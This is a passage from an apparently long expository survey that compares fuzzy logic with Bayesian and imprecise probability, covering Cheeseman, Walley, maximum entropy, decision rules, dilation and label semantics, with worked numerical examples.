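where the dash means the rate of change as x increases. For the squared distance, P(x) is just x. For a penalty of x³ if the event fails and x³ − 3x + 2 if it happens, P(x) is x². Under those rules someone who thinks rain 25 per cent likely does best to announce 0.5 for rain and about 0.87 for no rain. The two announcements add up to 1.37, but their squares add up to 1. A person could therefore use numbers that look nothing like probabilities and still be using probabilities on a different scale.

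The proof needs five assumptions:

- One number is enough to express uncertainty about an event.
- Every event turns out either true or false.
- The penalty is smooth, and smallest at the right answer.
- The total penalty is the sum of the separate ones.
- Nobody should hold numbers that some other set would beat however things turned out.

People who work with upper and lower probabilities reject the assumption that a single number can express uncertainty. Goodman and his co-authors, writing from the fuzzy logic side, instead challenged the assumption that penalties are added. They showed that if the penalties combine in some other way, there can be unbeatable numbers that no formula turns into probabilities. They also disputed Lindley's account of which measures his argument rules out. Some of the measures used in fuzzy logic are unbeatable even when penalties are added, and Zadeh's possibility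 measures, though beatable, are limits of such measures. For example, suppose the formula that turns a number x into a probability is P(x) = xⁿ, and two events that cannot both happen have the numbers 0.3 and 0.6. Then "one or the other" gets (0.3ⁿ + 0.6ⁿ)^(1/n), which is 0.9 for n = 1, 0.67 for n = 2 and 0.6001 for n = 10. As n grows, the rule approaches taking the larger number. This is a partial defense of possibility measures at best, because every measure in the sequence that approaches the limit can be converted into a probability.

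The objection to additive penalties has weakened since 1991. *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reports that Richard Pettigrew announced a version of the theorem that does not require them, that his proof was flawed, and that Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss later found correct proofs. Their version applies to "proper" penalties, under which someone whose beliefs are probabilities expects the lowest penalty from announcing them. Goodman and colleagues had imposed no such condition. A sceptic can fairly object that the condition is not neutral, because it protects honest probabilities from the start.

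The assumption fuzzy theorists care about most is that every event turns out true or false. If Robert is 180 cm tall, nothing settles whether a forecast about "Robert is tall" should be scored against 1 or 0. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) extends Lindley's argument to several non-standard logics, but their truth values are still only 0 and 1. The forecast could instead be scored against the degree to which Robert is tall, say 0.5. Someone who has probabilities for Robert's height then minimizes the expected squared penalty by announcing the average degree, which is Zadeh's 1968 formula for the probability of a fuzzy event. So this approach still uses probability, but to average degrees of truth instead of 0s and 1s.

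### Cheeseman's defence

Peter Cheeseman, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued for using probability in artificial intelligence. His paper *In Defense of Probability* (1985) describes the new theories of uncertainty, including fuzzy logic, as "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading". He thought most of their inventors had mistakenly assumed that a probability must be a frequency. On that assumption, a vague boundary such as that of "tall" seems to lie outside probability theory, because it is silly to ask how often a particular man is tall. The difficulty disappears if a probability measures belief given some evidence.

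One of Cheeseman's cases came from the builders of a medical expert system. A doctor agreed that three observations gave a 0.7 probability that a patient's infection was streptococcus, but would not accept that they therefore gave a 0.3 probability that it was something else. He did not want evidence for streptococcus to count as evidence against it. The builders decided that they needed separate scores for and against a hypothesis. Cheeseman pointed out that they had ignored how probable streptococcus was before the observations. If that probability was 0.01, the observations raised it to 0.7 and cut the probability of something else from 0.99 to 0.3, and both changes strongly support streptococcus.

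Cheeseman also relied on a result by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox showed that the rules of probability follow if a single number expresses how plausible a statement is, the numbers agree with logic at the extremes, the order of reasoning makes no difference, equivalent problems get equal answers, and a few similar conditions hold. Cheeseman concluded that fuzzy set theory must break at least one of these conditions, and it does. "The ball is large or not large" is a logical truth, but fuzzy logic gives it 0.6 if the ball is large to degree 0.6. A fuzzy logician would reply that 0.6 measures how well the words fit, not how plausible the statement is, so Cox's conditions never applied to it.

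In a companion piece, *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, Cheeseman (1985) made the bolder claim that fuzzy approaches use the same representation as the corresponding probabilistic ones, and that probability assumes less where the calculations differ. To support this, he proposed a probabilistic account of vague classes, in which each class has a prototype and an object's degree of membership is the probability that a member of the class would have the object's features.

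This gives the wrong result for "tall". Hardly any tall men are 210 cm, so the probability that a tall man has that height is tiny, yet a man of 210 cm is clearly tall. The account works much better if it uses the probability of the word given the height instead.

### Membership as the use of a word

Under the likelihood interpretation of fuzzy sets, the membership degree of 180 cm in "tall" is proportional to the probability that a randomly chosen person, told only that John is 180 cm tall, would choose "tall" from a list of descriptions. Cattaneo, in *The Likelihood Interpretation as the Foundation of Fuzzy Set Theory*, calls this probably the oldest interpretation of fuzzy sets, and traces it to work published before Zadeh's 1965 paper.

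Statisticians call the probability of a fixed word, treated as a function of height, a likelihood. The probabilities of all the words on the list add up to 1 at any given height, but one word's likelihoods across different heights need not add up to any particular total, and the same is true of membership degrees.

Bayes' rule uses the likelihood to update beliefs in response to a word. It multiplies the earlier probability of each value by the probability of the word given that value, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For example, suppose somebody draws a person from the group of eight ages used for the probability of a fuzzy event and reports only that the person is young.

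| Age | Probability before | Chance of being called "young" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 35 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 45 to 55 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

The average age drops from 37 to just under 27. The products add up to 0.335 before rescaling, the same figure Zadeh's formula gave for the probability of "young". On this reading, 0.335 is the probability that the speaker would call a randomly drawn person young.

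The table also shows how a Bayesian answer differs from a possibility distribution. Given "Mary is young", an age of 30 is possible to degree 0.5 and an age of 20 to degree 1, whatever group Mary belongs to. The Bayesian listener finds the two ages equally probable because the group has twice as many 30-year-olds as 20-year-olds.

Cattaneo notes that only the ratios between degrees carry information, since multiplying the whole middle column by 0.9 would leave the last column unchanged. He also notes that the curve depends on the question. If "very tall" is on the list, people will choose it for a man of 205 cm, and the curve for plain "tall" will fall again at the top. Zadeh's squaring rule could not distinguish "tall" from "very tall" for such a man. The drawback is that "tall" no longer has one membership function, since a yes-or-no question would give a curve that keeps rising.

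Singpurwalla and Booker (2004), in *Membership functions and probability measures of fuzzy sets*, argued in a leading American statistics journal that probability theory is rich enough to include fuzzy sets. They asked the reader to imagine a genie, borrowed from the mathematician Laplace, who can classify everything without error. Ordinary people are uncertain how the genie would classify a given case. They treat a membership function as an expert's testimony and combine it with their own beliefs by Bayes' rule.

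*Linking Probability Theory and Fuzzy Sets* (Booker, Bement and colleagues, 2002), an earlier version of the work, includes a worked example in which an engineer has probabilities for the reliability of a car component, but its supplier can describe it only with fuzzy sets running from "excellent" to "ridiculous". Combining the two gives "excellent" a probability of 0.74 and "nominal" 0.17. The example is poor evidence for the method because the engineer's thirteen prior probabilities add up to about 6 instead of 1, and the chance that a component with a reliability of 0.999 counts as excellent is only 0.17.

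Gunter Maris of the Dutch testing institute Cito went further in a comment titled *Fuzzy Set Theory ⊂ Probability Theory?* (Maris, 2005), where the symbol means "is part of". He proved that any membership function can be written as a conditional probability. In his construction, each case has an observed feature, such as height, and an unobserved one, and the two together determine whether the case belongs to the set. A fuzzy set is then an ordinary set for which the data on the second feature is missing. Whether "and" becomes Zadeh's min or another operation depends on how the unobserved features of two words are related.

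Singpurwalla and Booker denied that Zadeh's 1968 formula gives a proper probability. Maris showed that it does, and that their own measure represents something different. In his version, their measure is the probability that the person drawn is young given that an expert has called that person young. For the eight ages, this probability is 0.68, while Zadeh's formula gives 0.335.

Maris's theorem is correct but shows little, because any function with values between 0 and 1 can serve as the conditional probability of some event. It matters whether that event exists, and the genie's sharp boundary between tall and not tall is hard to believe in. Giulianella Coletti and Romano Scozzafava avoided this boundary in a 2004 paper by using the event that a person *claims* the property holds. A person either makes the claim or does not, so the event is sharp even though the word is vague.

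### Where the curve comes from

All of these accounts need somebody to supply the curve, and linguists and psychologists have tried to derive it. From 2013 Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman developed a model in which "tall" means "taller than some threshold", with no fixed threshold. The listener works out the height and the threshold together, assuming that the speaker chooses words to be informative.

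In a toy example, a quarter of a population are 170 cm tall, half are 180 and a quarter are 190, and the threshold for "tall" is equally likely to be any of these heights. The speaker can say "tall" or say nothing. In the simplest form of the model, the speaker calls someone who reaches the threshold "tall" with probability 1/(1 + Z), where Z is the share of the population that reaches it. The speaker uses the word half the time if everybody reaches the threshold, because it then carries no information, and 80 per cent of the time if only the tallest quarter do.

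Averaged over the three thresholds, the probability of being called tall is 0.17 at 170 cm, 0.36 at 180 cm and 0.62 at 190 cm. These probabilities form a membership function for "tall", so nobody has to specify one separately. A listener who hears "tall" raises the probability of 190 cm from 0.25 to 0.41 and lowers that of 170 cm from 0.25 to 0.11.

The curve also shifts with the comparison group. In a basketball club where 80 per cent of the players are 190 cm, 15 per cent are 180 and 5 per cent are 170, the chance that a player of 190 cm gets called tall drops from 0.62 to 0.52. Zadeh's method would need a new membership function for the club, whereas the probabilistic model needs only the distribution of heights there, although it relies on assumptions about how speakers choose their words.

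### Palmer's answers to the test problems

In 2004 Jason Palmer, a reader of the mailing list on uncertainty in AI, took up Zadeh's challenge and answered five of his test problems. He granted that "tall" and "small" have no hard boundaries, but argued that someone who has to answer "Is this small?" says yes or no, and that a judge has to rule on whether a skater broke the law. What happens next depends on the decision, so Palmer proposed to predict the decision, using the probability that a person will apply the word to a thing of a given size. He saw no need to ask whether the thing really is small.

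The argument fits verdicts better than sentencing. A judge may base a fine on how far over the limit a driver was going, so the degree still matters after the ruling. Palmer could treat the amount of the fine as another decision to predict, but it isn't a yes-or-no decision.

For the box in which most balls are black and there are several times as many black as white, Palmer observed that the chance of drawing a white ball is 1/(1 + T), where T is the number of black balls for every white one, so the total number of balls does not matter. He suggested a spread of values for T with a mean of 3, which makes the answer a little over 0.25. Zadeh's method gave "about 0.2" because the membership function for "several" in that calculation favoured 3 to 5. The answers differ because the two men interpreted "several" differently, not because they used different theories.

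Robert usually leaves for home at about 5:30 and takes about thirty minutes, and the problem is to determine whether he is home at about 6:15. Palmer gave the departure time and the travel time each a probability distribution and combined them, which assumes that they are independent. He then mistakenly proposed to find the probability that Robert *arrives* within a small window around 6:15, although Robert may already be home by then. If both times are normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of ten minutes, the probability that he arrives between 6:10 and 6:20 is 0.16, but the probability that he is home by 6:15 is 0.86.

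Infinitely many distributions of height fit "most Swedes are tall", so Palmer needed a further principle to answer the Swedes problem. He chose the distribution with maximum entropy, which is the one that spreads probability most evenly while meeting the stated conditions. With the earlier curve for "tall", heights between 150 and 200 cm, and "most" read as 0.8, the average height is about 188 cm. Lowering the minimum to 130 cm reduces this average by only about 1 cm, but the same change moved the lower end of Zadeh's fully possible range from 182 to 178 cm.

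Cheeseman had already defended maximum entropy as the choice that assumes the least. Someone who knows that a die is loaded, but not towards which face, should give a six a probability of 1/6, because choosing any other number would mean assuming something unknown about the loading. The 1/6 is a neutral baseline, not a prediction that the die is fair, and departures from it in later throws show what information was missing.

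### Robert by maximum entropy

The small version of the Robert problem can be solved by hand in the same way. Keep the four arrival times from 5:45 to 6:45 and their degrees of "about 6", and read "usually" as the condition that the expected degree is 0.8:

0.5p₁ + p₂ + 0.5p₃ = 0.8

Maximizing entropy then makes each probability depend only on the degree, and multiplies it by the same factor t each time the degree rises by 0.5. The four probabilities are in the proportions t : t² : t : 1, which total (1 + t)². The expected degree is t/(1 + t), which is 0.8 when t = 4. The probabilities are then 0.16, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, and Robert is home at 6:30 with probability 0.96. If "usually" means an expected degree of 0.7, that probability is 0.91. In general it is 1 − (1 − m)², where m is the expected degree.

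The fuzzy solution gave a range, with every probability from 0.8 to 1 fully possible. Both methods start from the same premise, and an expected degree of exactly 0.8 does allow any probability from 0.8 to 1. Maximum entropy added assumptions that aren't in the premise. It made arriving 15 minutes early as probable as arriving 15 minutes late. It also assumed a pattern for lateness, since the formula 1 − (1 − m)² is what one would get if Robert missed 6:30 only when two independent things went wrong, each with a probability of 0.2.

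The answer also depends on which arrival times are listed, even though the sentence about Robert stays the same. In this version the only late arrival is 6:45. If Robert might also come home at any quarter-hour from then until midnight, there are 22 late times, t becomes 11, and the probability that he is home at 6:30 falls to 0.87. Adding still later times lowers the probability towards 0.8, the bottom of the fuzzy range.

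In the telephone example, at $5 and $4 the caller should choose the station-to-station call whichever list is right. But at $5 and $4.50, where the break-even point is 0.9 and the fuzzy theory gave no recommendation, the maximum entropy recommendation depends on the list. It is the station-to-station call if the list stops at 6:45 and the person-to-person call if it runs to midnight.

Cheeseman replied to a version of this objection, in which the answer changes when the possibilities are regrouped. He argued that the arbitrariness disappears once the possibilities are real ones. For example, a ship lost in the Atlantic should have equal probability of being in equal areas of sea, which determines the probability of each latitude. For Robert, the clock supplies equal intervals, but we aren't told how late he might be. A sensible Bayesian would assume that a man who usually gets home at about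 six is far likelier to arrive at 6:45 than at 11:30. This is a good assumption and gives the caller a usable number, but that number depends on what the caller knows about commuters, just as Zadeh's range for the Swedes depended on an unstated minimum height.

### Zadeh's replies

Reading "usually" as exactly 0.8 is a choice, and few speakers would defend that exact number. The standard Bayesian remedy is a second-order probability, a distribution over the possible values of the unknown probability. Laskey had suggested it in the exchange that Weiss joined, and Zadeh objected that it assumes people know the second-order distribution precisely, which is no more realistic than assuming they know the probability itself.

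Zadeh was right that the precision is invented, but so is the precision in his own method, because somebody has to decide that "usually" starts at 0.6 and is fully satisfied at 0.8. The practical remedy in both cases is to vary the invented numbers and check whether the answer changes. In the Robert example it hardly changes. If the expected degree could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9 with equal probability, the chance that Robert is home is 0.957 instead of 0.96.

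Zadeh also objected that second-order distributions make no difference, because people usually finish an analysis by taking expected values, and a spread of probabilities then gives the same result as its mean. This is true for a single decision. If the chance that Robert is home is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, the person-to-person call costs $4 on average, as it would if the chance were 0.8. Cheeseman had stated the same fact sixteen years earlier and counted it in favour of probability, because it means one number is enough when a person has to act at once.

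A belief split evenly between a 0.7 and a 0.9 chance that Robert is home at 6:30 gives the same probability for a single day as a flat 0.8, but the two differ when there are several days to predict or something to learn. If the unknown chance is the same every day, the split belief gives a probability of about 0.19 that he is home ten days running, which is the average of 0.7¹⁰ and 0.9¹⁰. A flat 0.8 with independent days gives 0.11. If he is home on the first five days, the split belief's probability for the next day rises to 0.86, while the flat 0.8 does not change.

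Cheeseman's own example was a box that prints digits. Before it starts, the probability that the next digit is a 7 is 0.1. After it has printed 10,000 patternless digits, a thousand of them 7s, the probability is still 0.1, but the standard deviation of that estimate is only 0.003, so watching longer would add little. In his remark about the mean, Zadeh therefore overlooks the main use of second-order probabilities, which is to record how much is left to learn.

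His last reply, in a message of July 2008, concerned the nature of vagueness. He wrote that imprecision in language comes from the elasticity of meaning, not from its probability. He thought that context stretches a word's meaning in a way that a distribution over possible meanings does not capture. He returned to the problem of Vera's age, in a version where her daughter is in her mid-thirties, her son is in his mid-twenties, and mothers are usually between about 20 and about 40 when a child is born. With round numbers for these ages, Vera is between 55 and 65. In his view, intervals would fit the meaning more closely, fuzzy intervals more closely still, and a fuzzy "usually" most closely. He held that Bayesian models fit it less well than the version with a fuzzy "usually" and take more computation.

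Zadeh did not set up a Bayesian model of Vera, though one takes only a few lines. The model can assume that the ages at which women have children follow a bell curve centred on 30, with 95 per cent of them between 20 and 40. It can also assume that the daughter is 35 and the son 25, and treat their births as separate draws from the curve, ten years apart. Under these assumptions, Vera was most probably 25 when her daughter was born, so she is about 60 now, give or take seven years. Fuller models that leave the children's ages open would take more work, as would Zadeh's method.

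Konrad Scheffler, a computer scientist at Stellenbosch University, asked Zadeh whether elasticity was anything more than Bayesian probability (Scheffler 2008). The way a word's meaning stretches with context, at least, gives Zadeh no advantage, because the probability that somebody calls a man tall can depend on the people around him as well as on his height, as it does in Lassiter and Goodman's model. If elasticity is something more, the difference has to lie in borderline cases, where a Bayesian sees uncertainty about which word a speaker will use and Zadeh saw a word that partly fits.

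## The case that upper and lower probabilities are enough

Some of Zadeh's critics agreed with him that single-number probabilities are too precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody could sensibly defend an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. But these critics thought that a lower and an upper bound on the probability were enough to express such ignorance, and that bounds had a clearer meaning than Zadeh's degrees because a person can use them to decide which bets to accept.

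The statistician Peter Walley developed this view furthest. In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (1996), he compared it with Bayesian probability, the possibility measures of fuzzy logic, and Dempster–Shafer theory, which attaches probabilities to sets of outcomes. Expert systems are programs that combine specialists' judgements to give advice, such as a medical diagnosis.

### Buying and selling prices

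Walley's theory is about prices for gambles, which are uncertain rewards. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if Robert is home at 6:30. A Bayesian who thinks the probability that he is home is 0.85 will buy the ticket for anything below 85 cents and sell it for anything above. Walley saw no reason why everyone should have a single price like this for every ticket, and called the requirement that they do the "dogma of precision".

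In Walley's theory, a person has a lower price, up to which they will buy a gamble, and an upper price, above which they will sell it. Between the two, they need not do either. For a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, these prices are the event's lower and upper probabilities. A caller who would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Robert is home, but would never sell it for less than $1, gives his being home a lower probability of 0.8 and an upper probability of 1. A common objection is that two numbers demand twice as much precision as one. Walley answered that the bounds can be loose, just as one can place Aristotle's life between 400 and 300 BC without knowing his exact dates.

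Betting prices can be inconsistent. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. Walley's minimum requirement is that prices avoid such a sure loss.

His stronger requirement is coherence. Suppose somebody will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket on a red marble and up to 30 cents for one on a blue marble, but only 50 cents for a ticket on "red or blue". They face no sure loss, but the two separate tickets do the same job as the joint one, so they are already committed to paying 60 cents for it. Formally, the lower prices L are coherent if, for all gambles X and Y and every positive number λ,

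L(X) ≥ the smallest possible payoff of X

L(λX) = λL(X)

L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y)

In ordinary probability the last line is an equality.

The rule for drawing conclusions, natural extension, finds the highest price that a person's existing judgements commit them to paying for any other gamble. In Walley's example, somebody thinks that a football team will probably not win, that a win is more likely than a draw, and that a draw is more likely than a loss. If the three probabilities are w, d and l, then w ≤ 1/2, w ≥ d and d ≥ l. The distributions that satisfy these conditions form a triangle with corners at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The extreme values occur at the corners, so the probability of a win is between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3.

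Maximum entropy, the principle Palmer used for the Swedes, picks the first corner. It would pick the same distribution for somebody who knew nothing about the match, so the three judgements do not affect the answer. This is a serious objection to treating maximum entropy as a summary of what a person knows, although people can still use it to make decisions.

### Words as bounds

Walley did not claim to be neutral, but he set out his criteria. A measure of uncertainty should have a clear interpretation, allow for imprecision, have justified rules of calculation, keep conclusions consistent with premises, and be practical to assess and compute. He rated Bayesian probability highly for its interpretation, rules and consistency, but thought it could not represent ignorance or loose verbal judgements.

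He credited fuzzy logic with drawing attention to verbal judgements. But the max and min rules and the membership functions seemed arbitrary to him as long as nobody could say what a degree of possibility was. He pointed out that Zadeh had treated a probability of 0.8 as "likely" to degree 0.9 in one example and to degree 0.5 in the next.

Walley proposed a simpler way to translate such words into upper and lower probabilities. "Extremely probable" means a lower probability of at least 0.98, "very probable" at least 0.75, and "probable" or "likely" at least 0.5. "Very unlikely" means an upper probability of at most 0.25, and "a good chance" means a probability between 0.4 and 0.85. He drew on studies of how people use these words, and chose cautious figures that most speakers would accept in most situations. Cheeseman had translated "probably" as 0.9, which commits someone who has heard only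 "probably A" to betting on A at odds of nine to one.

Caution makes the answer less precise, as the example of Michelle shows. It is very unlikely that she is old and likely that she is not young. In Walley's dictionary, these statements mean that the probability that she is old is at most 0.25 and the probability that she is young is at most 0.5, so the probability that she is neither is between 0.25 and 1. Narrower readings of the same words gave a range from 0.6 to 0.9. Walley's answer is safer, but a person might reasonably feel that the speaker had said more.

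### Possibility as a kind of upper probability

Walley also fitted possibility distributions into his theory. He supposed that "Mary is young" gives no reason to bet that she is above any particular age, but gives some reason to bet that she is below it. In his model, the lower probability that Mary is at most a given age rises steadily from 0 at 15 to 1 at 40. Someone who hears the sentence will therefore pay up to 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she is 25 or under, and the upper probability that she is older than 25 is 0.6.

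Zadeh could get the same 0.6 from a membership function for "young" that falls from 1 at 15 to 0 at 40. A possibility distribution defines coherent bounds if we take the upper probability of an event to be the degree of its most possible member, and the lower probability to be 1 minus the upper probability of the opposite event. This gives the degrees a meaning in terms of bets, and the max rule for "or" holds by definition.

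Walley and Gert de Cooman, a mathematician at Ghent University who had long worked on possibility measures, developed the idea in *A behavioral model for linguistic uncertainty* (2001) for words they called monotonic predicates. They argued that these words naturally produce possibility distributions. For example, "young" fits people less well the older they are, so the sentence about Mary supports only a nested series of claims, such as that she is under 40, under 30 or under 20. Lower bounds on nested events always generate a possibility measure.

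Other sentences do not fit this pattern. Suppose it is likely that Mary is young and also likely that she is older than 10. In Walley's reading, the upper probability that she is under 10 and the upper probability that she is over 40 are each 0.5. But the two probabilities could both be 0.5 at once, so the upper probability that she is one or the other is 1, whereas the max rule would give 0.5. Walley concluded that possibility measures are useful for words like "young" and "tall" but too restrictive as a general account of uncertainty.

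### "Usually" as a stack of credal sets

"Usually" is a vague word about probabilities, and Zadeh represents it with more than a single pair of bounds. In the Robert problem, each alpha-cut of "usually" defines a credal set containing every distribution of arrival times that gives "about 6" a probability in that cut. At level α, the lower probability that Robert is home at 6:30 is 0.6 + 0.2α and the upper probability is 1, so the fuzzy answer is a stack of ordinary imprecise answers, like the one Weiss built for Jane.

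Someone who thinks that bounds are enough will ask what the other layers of a fuzzy probability add. Walley objected that a fuzzy probability describes an exact probability that nobody knows. In Zadeh's theory, 0.7 can be possible to degree 0.5 as the true probability. But a colleague who says that Robert usually gets home at about six has probably never formed an exact probability, so it is unclear what the degree refers to.

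De Cooman and Walley later supplied an interpretation. De Cooman introduced a model in *Lower Desirability Functions* (1999) in which one person bets on whether another would find a gamble acceptable. De Cooman and Walley showed in *A possibilistic hierarchical model for behaviour under uncertainty* (2002) that a model of this type is mathematically equivalent to some of the earlier possibilistic models. In the Robert example, the caller bets on what the colleague would pay for the $1 ticket on Robert's being home. The caller is sure that the colleague would pay 60 cents. The caller would stake up to 50 cents to win $1 if the colleague would pay 70 cents, but would stake nothing on the colleague being willing to pay 80 cents.

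This gives every layer a practical meaning, though a different one from Zadeh's. He meant the degrees to express how well a number fits the word "usually", whereas here they express uncertainty about another person's behaviour.

If the caller only wants to bet on Robert, Walley's method reduces the stack of cuts to one pair of bounds, in effect by averaging their lower ends and their upper ends separately. For Robert this gives 0.7 to 1. For the football match, a fuzzy reading of the three judgements puts the probability of a loss between 0.11 and 0.28, instead of between 0 and 1/3. The range is narrower because, under the fuzzy reading, a larger difference satisfies "more likely than" better, which the speaker did not say.

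### Whether to play

Decisions are a good test of whether the layers matter. Suppose most of the balls in a box are black, and a player wins $10 if a ball drawn at random is black and loses $30 if it is white. If the proportion of black balls is *p*, the average gain in dollars is 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30. If the degree to which *p* counts as "most" rises from 0 at *p* = 0.6 to 1 at *p* = 0.8, the average gain ranges from −$6 to $10 at the widest cut and from $2 to $10 at the narrowest.

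The game breaks even when *p* is 0.75, which is "most" to degree 0.75. At every level above 0.75, the whole range is positive and the player should play. At lower levels the range straddles zero, and this is the case for which Zadeh admitted that there is no uncontroversial rule. Theorists of imprecise probability have proposed several rules, which give different advice at the widest cut:

| Rule | Comparison | Advice |
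|---|---|---|
| Maximin | lowest average gain: −$6 for playing, $0 for declining | decline |
| Maximax | highest average gain: $10 for playing, $0 for declining | play |
| Hurwicz, with equal weights | midpoint of the range: $2 for playing, $0 for declining | play |
| Minimax regret | most that one could miss out on: $6 by playing, $10 by declining | play |
| Maximality | neither option is better under every distribution | either |
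| E-admissibility | each option is best under some distribution | either |

Walley favoured maximality, which rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. The person may choose freely among the rest. Walley thought that any rule that always produced a single answer would be somewhat arbitrary, because imprecise information may leave several courses of action reasonable.

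E-admissibility, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, is stricter than Walley's rule. Suppose nothing is known about the box, and the choice is between a ticket paying $10 for a black ball, a ticket paying $10 for a white ball, and $4 in cash. Whatever the proportion of black balls, one of the tickets is worth at least $5 on average, so the cash is never the best option and Levi's rule excludes it. But neither ticket beats the cash under every distribution, so Walley's rule allows it. Maximin selects the cash, since either ticket might be worth nothing.

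Elga thought decisions exposed a deeper fault in imprecise probabilities. Suppose somebody knows nothing about the bias of a coin and is offered two bets in turn. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet has an average gain between −$10 and $15, so it seems permissible to refuse the first and then the second. But anybody who takes both wins $5 for certain. Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both. Other philosophers pointed out a rule that does, and he acknowledged this in an erratum. Maximality also forbids it if the person chooses a plan for both bets at the start, because taking both then beats refusing both under every distribution. It permits refusing both only if the person considers each bet in isolation.

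Zadeh's theory needs a decision rule as much as Walley's does. The stack's one useful addition is to show that the advice to play holds unless "most" includes proportions below 0.75. A player who doubts that anybody would call 74 per cent "most" can ignore the lower layers. The averaged bounds lose this information and run from −$2 to $10, which still straddles zero.

### Zadeh's objections

In his September 2001 reply to Laskey, Zadeh predicted that an interval representing a vague probability will widen to nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 after a few stages of computation. This often happens. For example, if five events each have a probability of at least 0.8, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other, the probability that all five occur can be anything from 0 to 1. If they are independent, it is at least 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

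But Zadeh's method has the same problem. Each level of a fuzzy probability is an interval, and at level 1 "usually" runs from 0.8 to 1. With five "usually" premises, the extension principle would therefore make every probability from 0 to 1 fully possible for the conclusion, unless the user assumed independence there too.

Walley replied that wide intervals show how little the premises imply. He considered an expert who says that every A is a B and that at least 99.9 per cent of B's are C's. These statements imply nothing about the proportion of A's that are C's. If another method gave a proportion above zero, the expert could contradict it by adding that no A is a C. That is consistent with the first two statements, so the method must have relied on an extra assumption.

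Walley's remedy is to ask the expert for more information. One useful addition is the share of B's that are A's, which also limited the error in the bird example. Another is the judgement that A and C are independent among the B's, in which case at least 99.9 per cent of A's are C's. He accepted that large systems would need independence assumptions to produce useful answers, but wanted the program to state them and show the results with and without them.

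More troublingly, the bounds can also widen when somebody learns something. In another of Walley's examples, a device produces a whole number from 1 to 10,000. With probability 0.99 it draws the number uniformly from the whole range, and otherwise an unknown mechanism picks it. Before anyone sees the number, the probability of a uniform draw is exactly 0.99. Suppose the number is 4,217. If the unknown mechanism always produces 4,217, the probability of a uniform draw falls to 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.01), just under 0.01. If the mechanism never produces 4,217, the probability rises to 1. So the bounds widen from exactly 0.99 to a range from about 0.01 to 1, and the same would happen with any other number.

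This effect, called dilation, is hard to accept, since the person knows beforehand that looking at the number will make their opinion vaguer. But a narrower answer can be worse. The updating rule of Dempster–Shafer theory gives a single value just under 0.01, whichever number appears. Someone who followed it would pay 99 cents for a $1 ticket on an even draw and then, after seeing any number, sell the ticket back for a cent.

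Zadeh had also asked whether there is a general definition of conditional probability when the underlying probabilities are imprecise. Walley's theory has one, which he called the generalized Bayes rule. The lower price of a gamble X, given that an event B happens, is the number x for which

L(B(X − x)) = 0

Here B is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so the formula describes buying X at price x, with the purchase cancelled unless B happens. The result is the same as updating every distribution in the credal set by the ordinary rule and taking the lowest answer. In the football example, someone who learns that the match was not a draw updates the three corners and gets probabilities of 1/2, 1 and 2/3 for a win, so the win now has a lower probability of 1/2 and an upper probability of 1.

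The rule works only if the lower probability of B is above zero, and everyday information often doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the caller rings just after 6:00, finds that Robert is not there, and wants to know the probability that he will be home at 6:30. In the version of the problem with four arrival times, he must now arrive at either 6:15 or 6:45. The premise that he usually returns at about six allows distributions in which he is never this late, so the lower probability that he is still out is 0. Some of the remaining distributions make 6:15 certain and others make 6:45 certain, so the answer can be anything from 0 to 1.

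Walley's own example gives an even odder result. If somebody who has heard that Mary is young then learns that she is at least five years old, every age from 5 to 40 becomes fully possible, and "young" only excludes ages over 40. He conceded that the Dempster–Shafer rule, which leaves the original degrees of possibility unchanged, is arguably more reasonable in this case. Zadeh's question therefore has an answer, but the answer is sometimes too weak to use.

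A related weakness is that somebody who starts with bounds of 0 and 1 may never learn anything. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Suppose the caller starts with no idea how likely Robert is to be home at 6:30, then finds him there ten days in a row. The credal set still includes distributions that put almost all their weight on a low chance, and ten days of evidence do not shift them enough, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1.

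The layers of a fuzzy probability are useful here. *A Generalization of Credal Networks* (Cattaneo 2009) treats a fuzzy probability as an interval together with the relative plausibility, given the data, of the values inside it. If the chance of success is *p*, the probability of ten successes in a row is *p*¹⁰. Using this as the degree of *p* gives a degree of 1 when *p* is 1, 0.35 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.001 when *p* is 0.5. The alpha-cut at level 0.1 runs from 0.79 to 1, so the caller has learned a good deal. Because these degrees come from evidence, they are easier to defend than degrees somebody has chosen to express the meaning of a word.

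### Lawry's label semantics

Imprecise probability is a family of theories, and its researchers have not settled on one. SIPTA's *Proceedings of the Fifth International Symposium on Imprecise Probability* (2007) reports a widespread belief that no single theory is consistently better than the others. Jonathan Lawry of the University of Bristol has developed label semantics, a theory that stands between Zadeh's and Walley's.

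Lawry rejects the idea that "John is tall" is partly true. He thinks a speaker has to decide whether a word is appropriate, and that the vagueness lies in the speaker's uncertainty about the conventions for using it. Speakers act as if the whole community shared a set of conventions, although nobody has laid them down and they may not exist in any formal sense. Lawry calls this assumption the epistemic stance. It serves much the same purpose as Singpurwalla and Booker's imagined genie, but does not require anyone to believe that an exact boundary exists.

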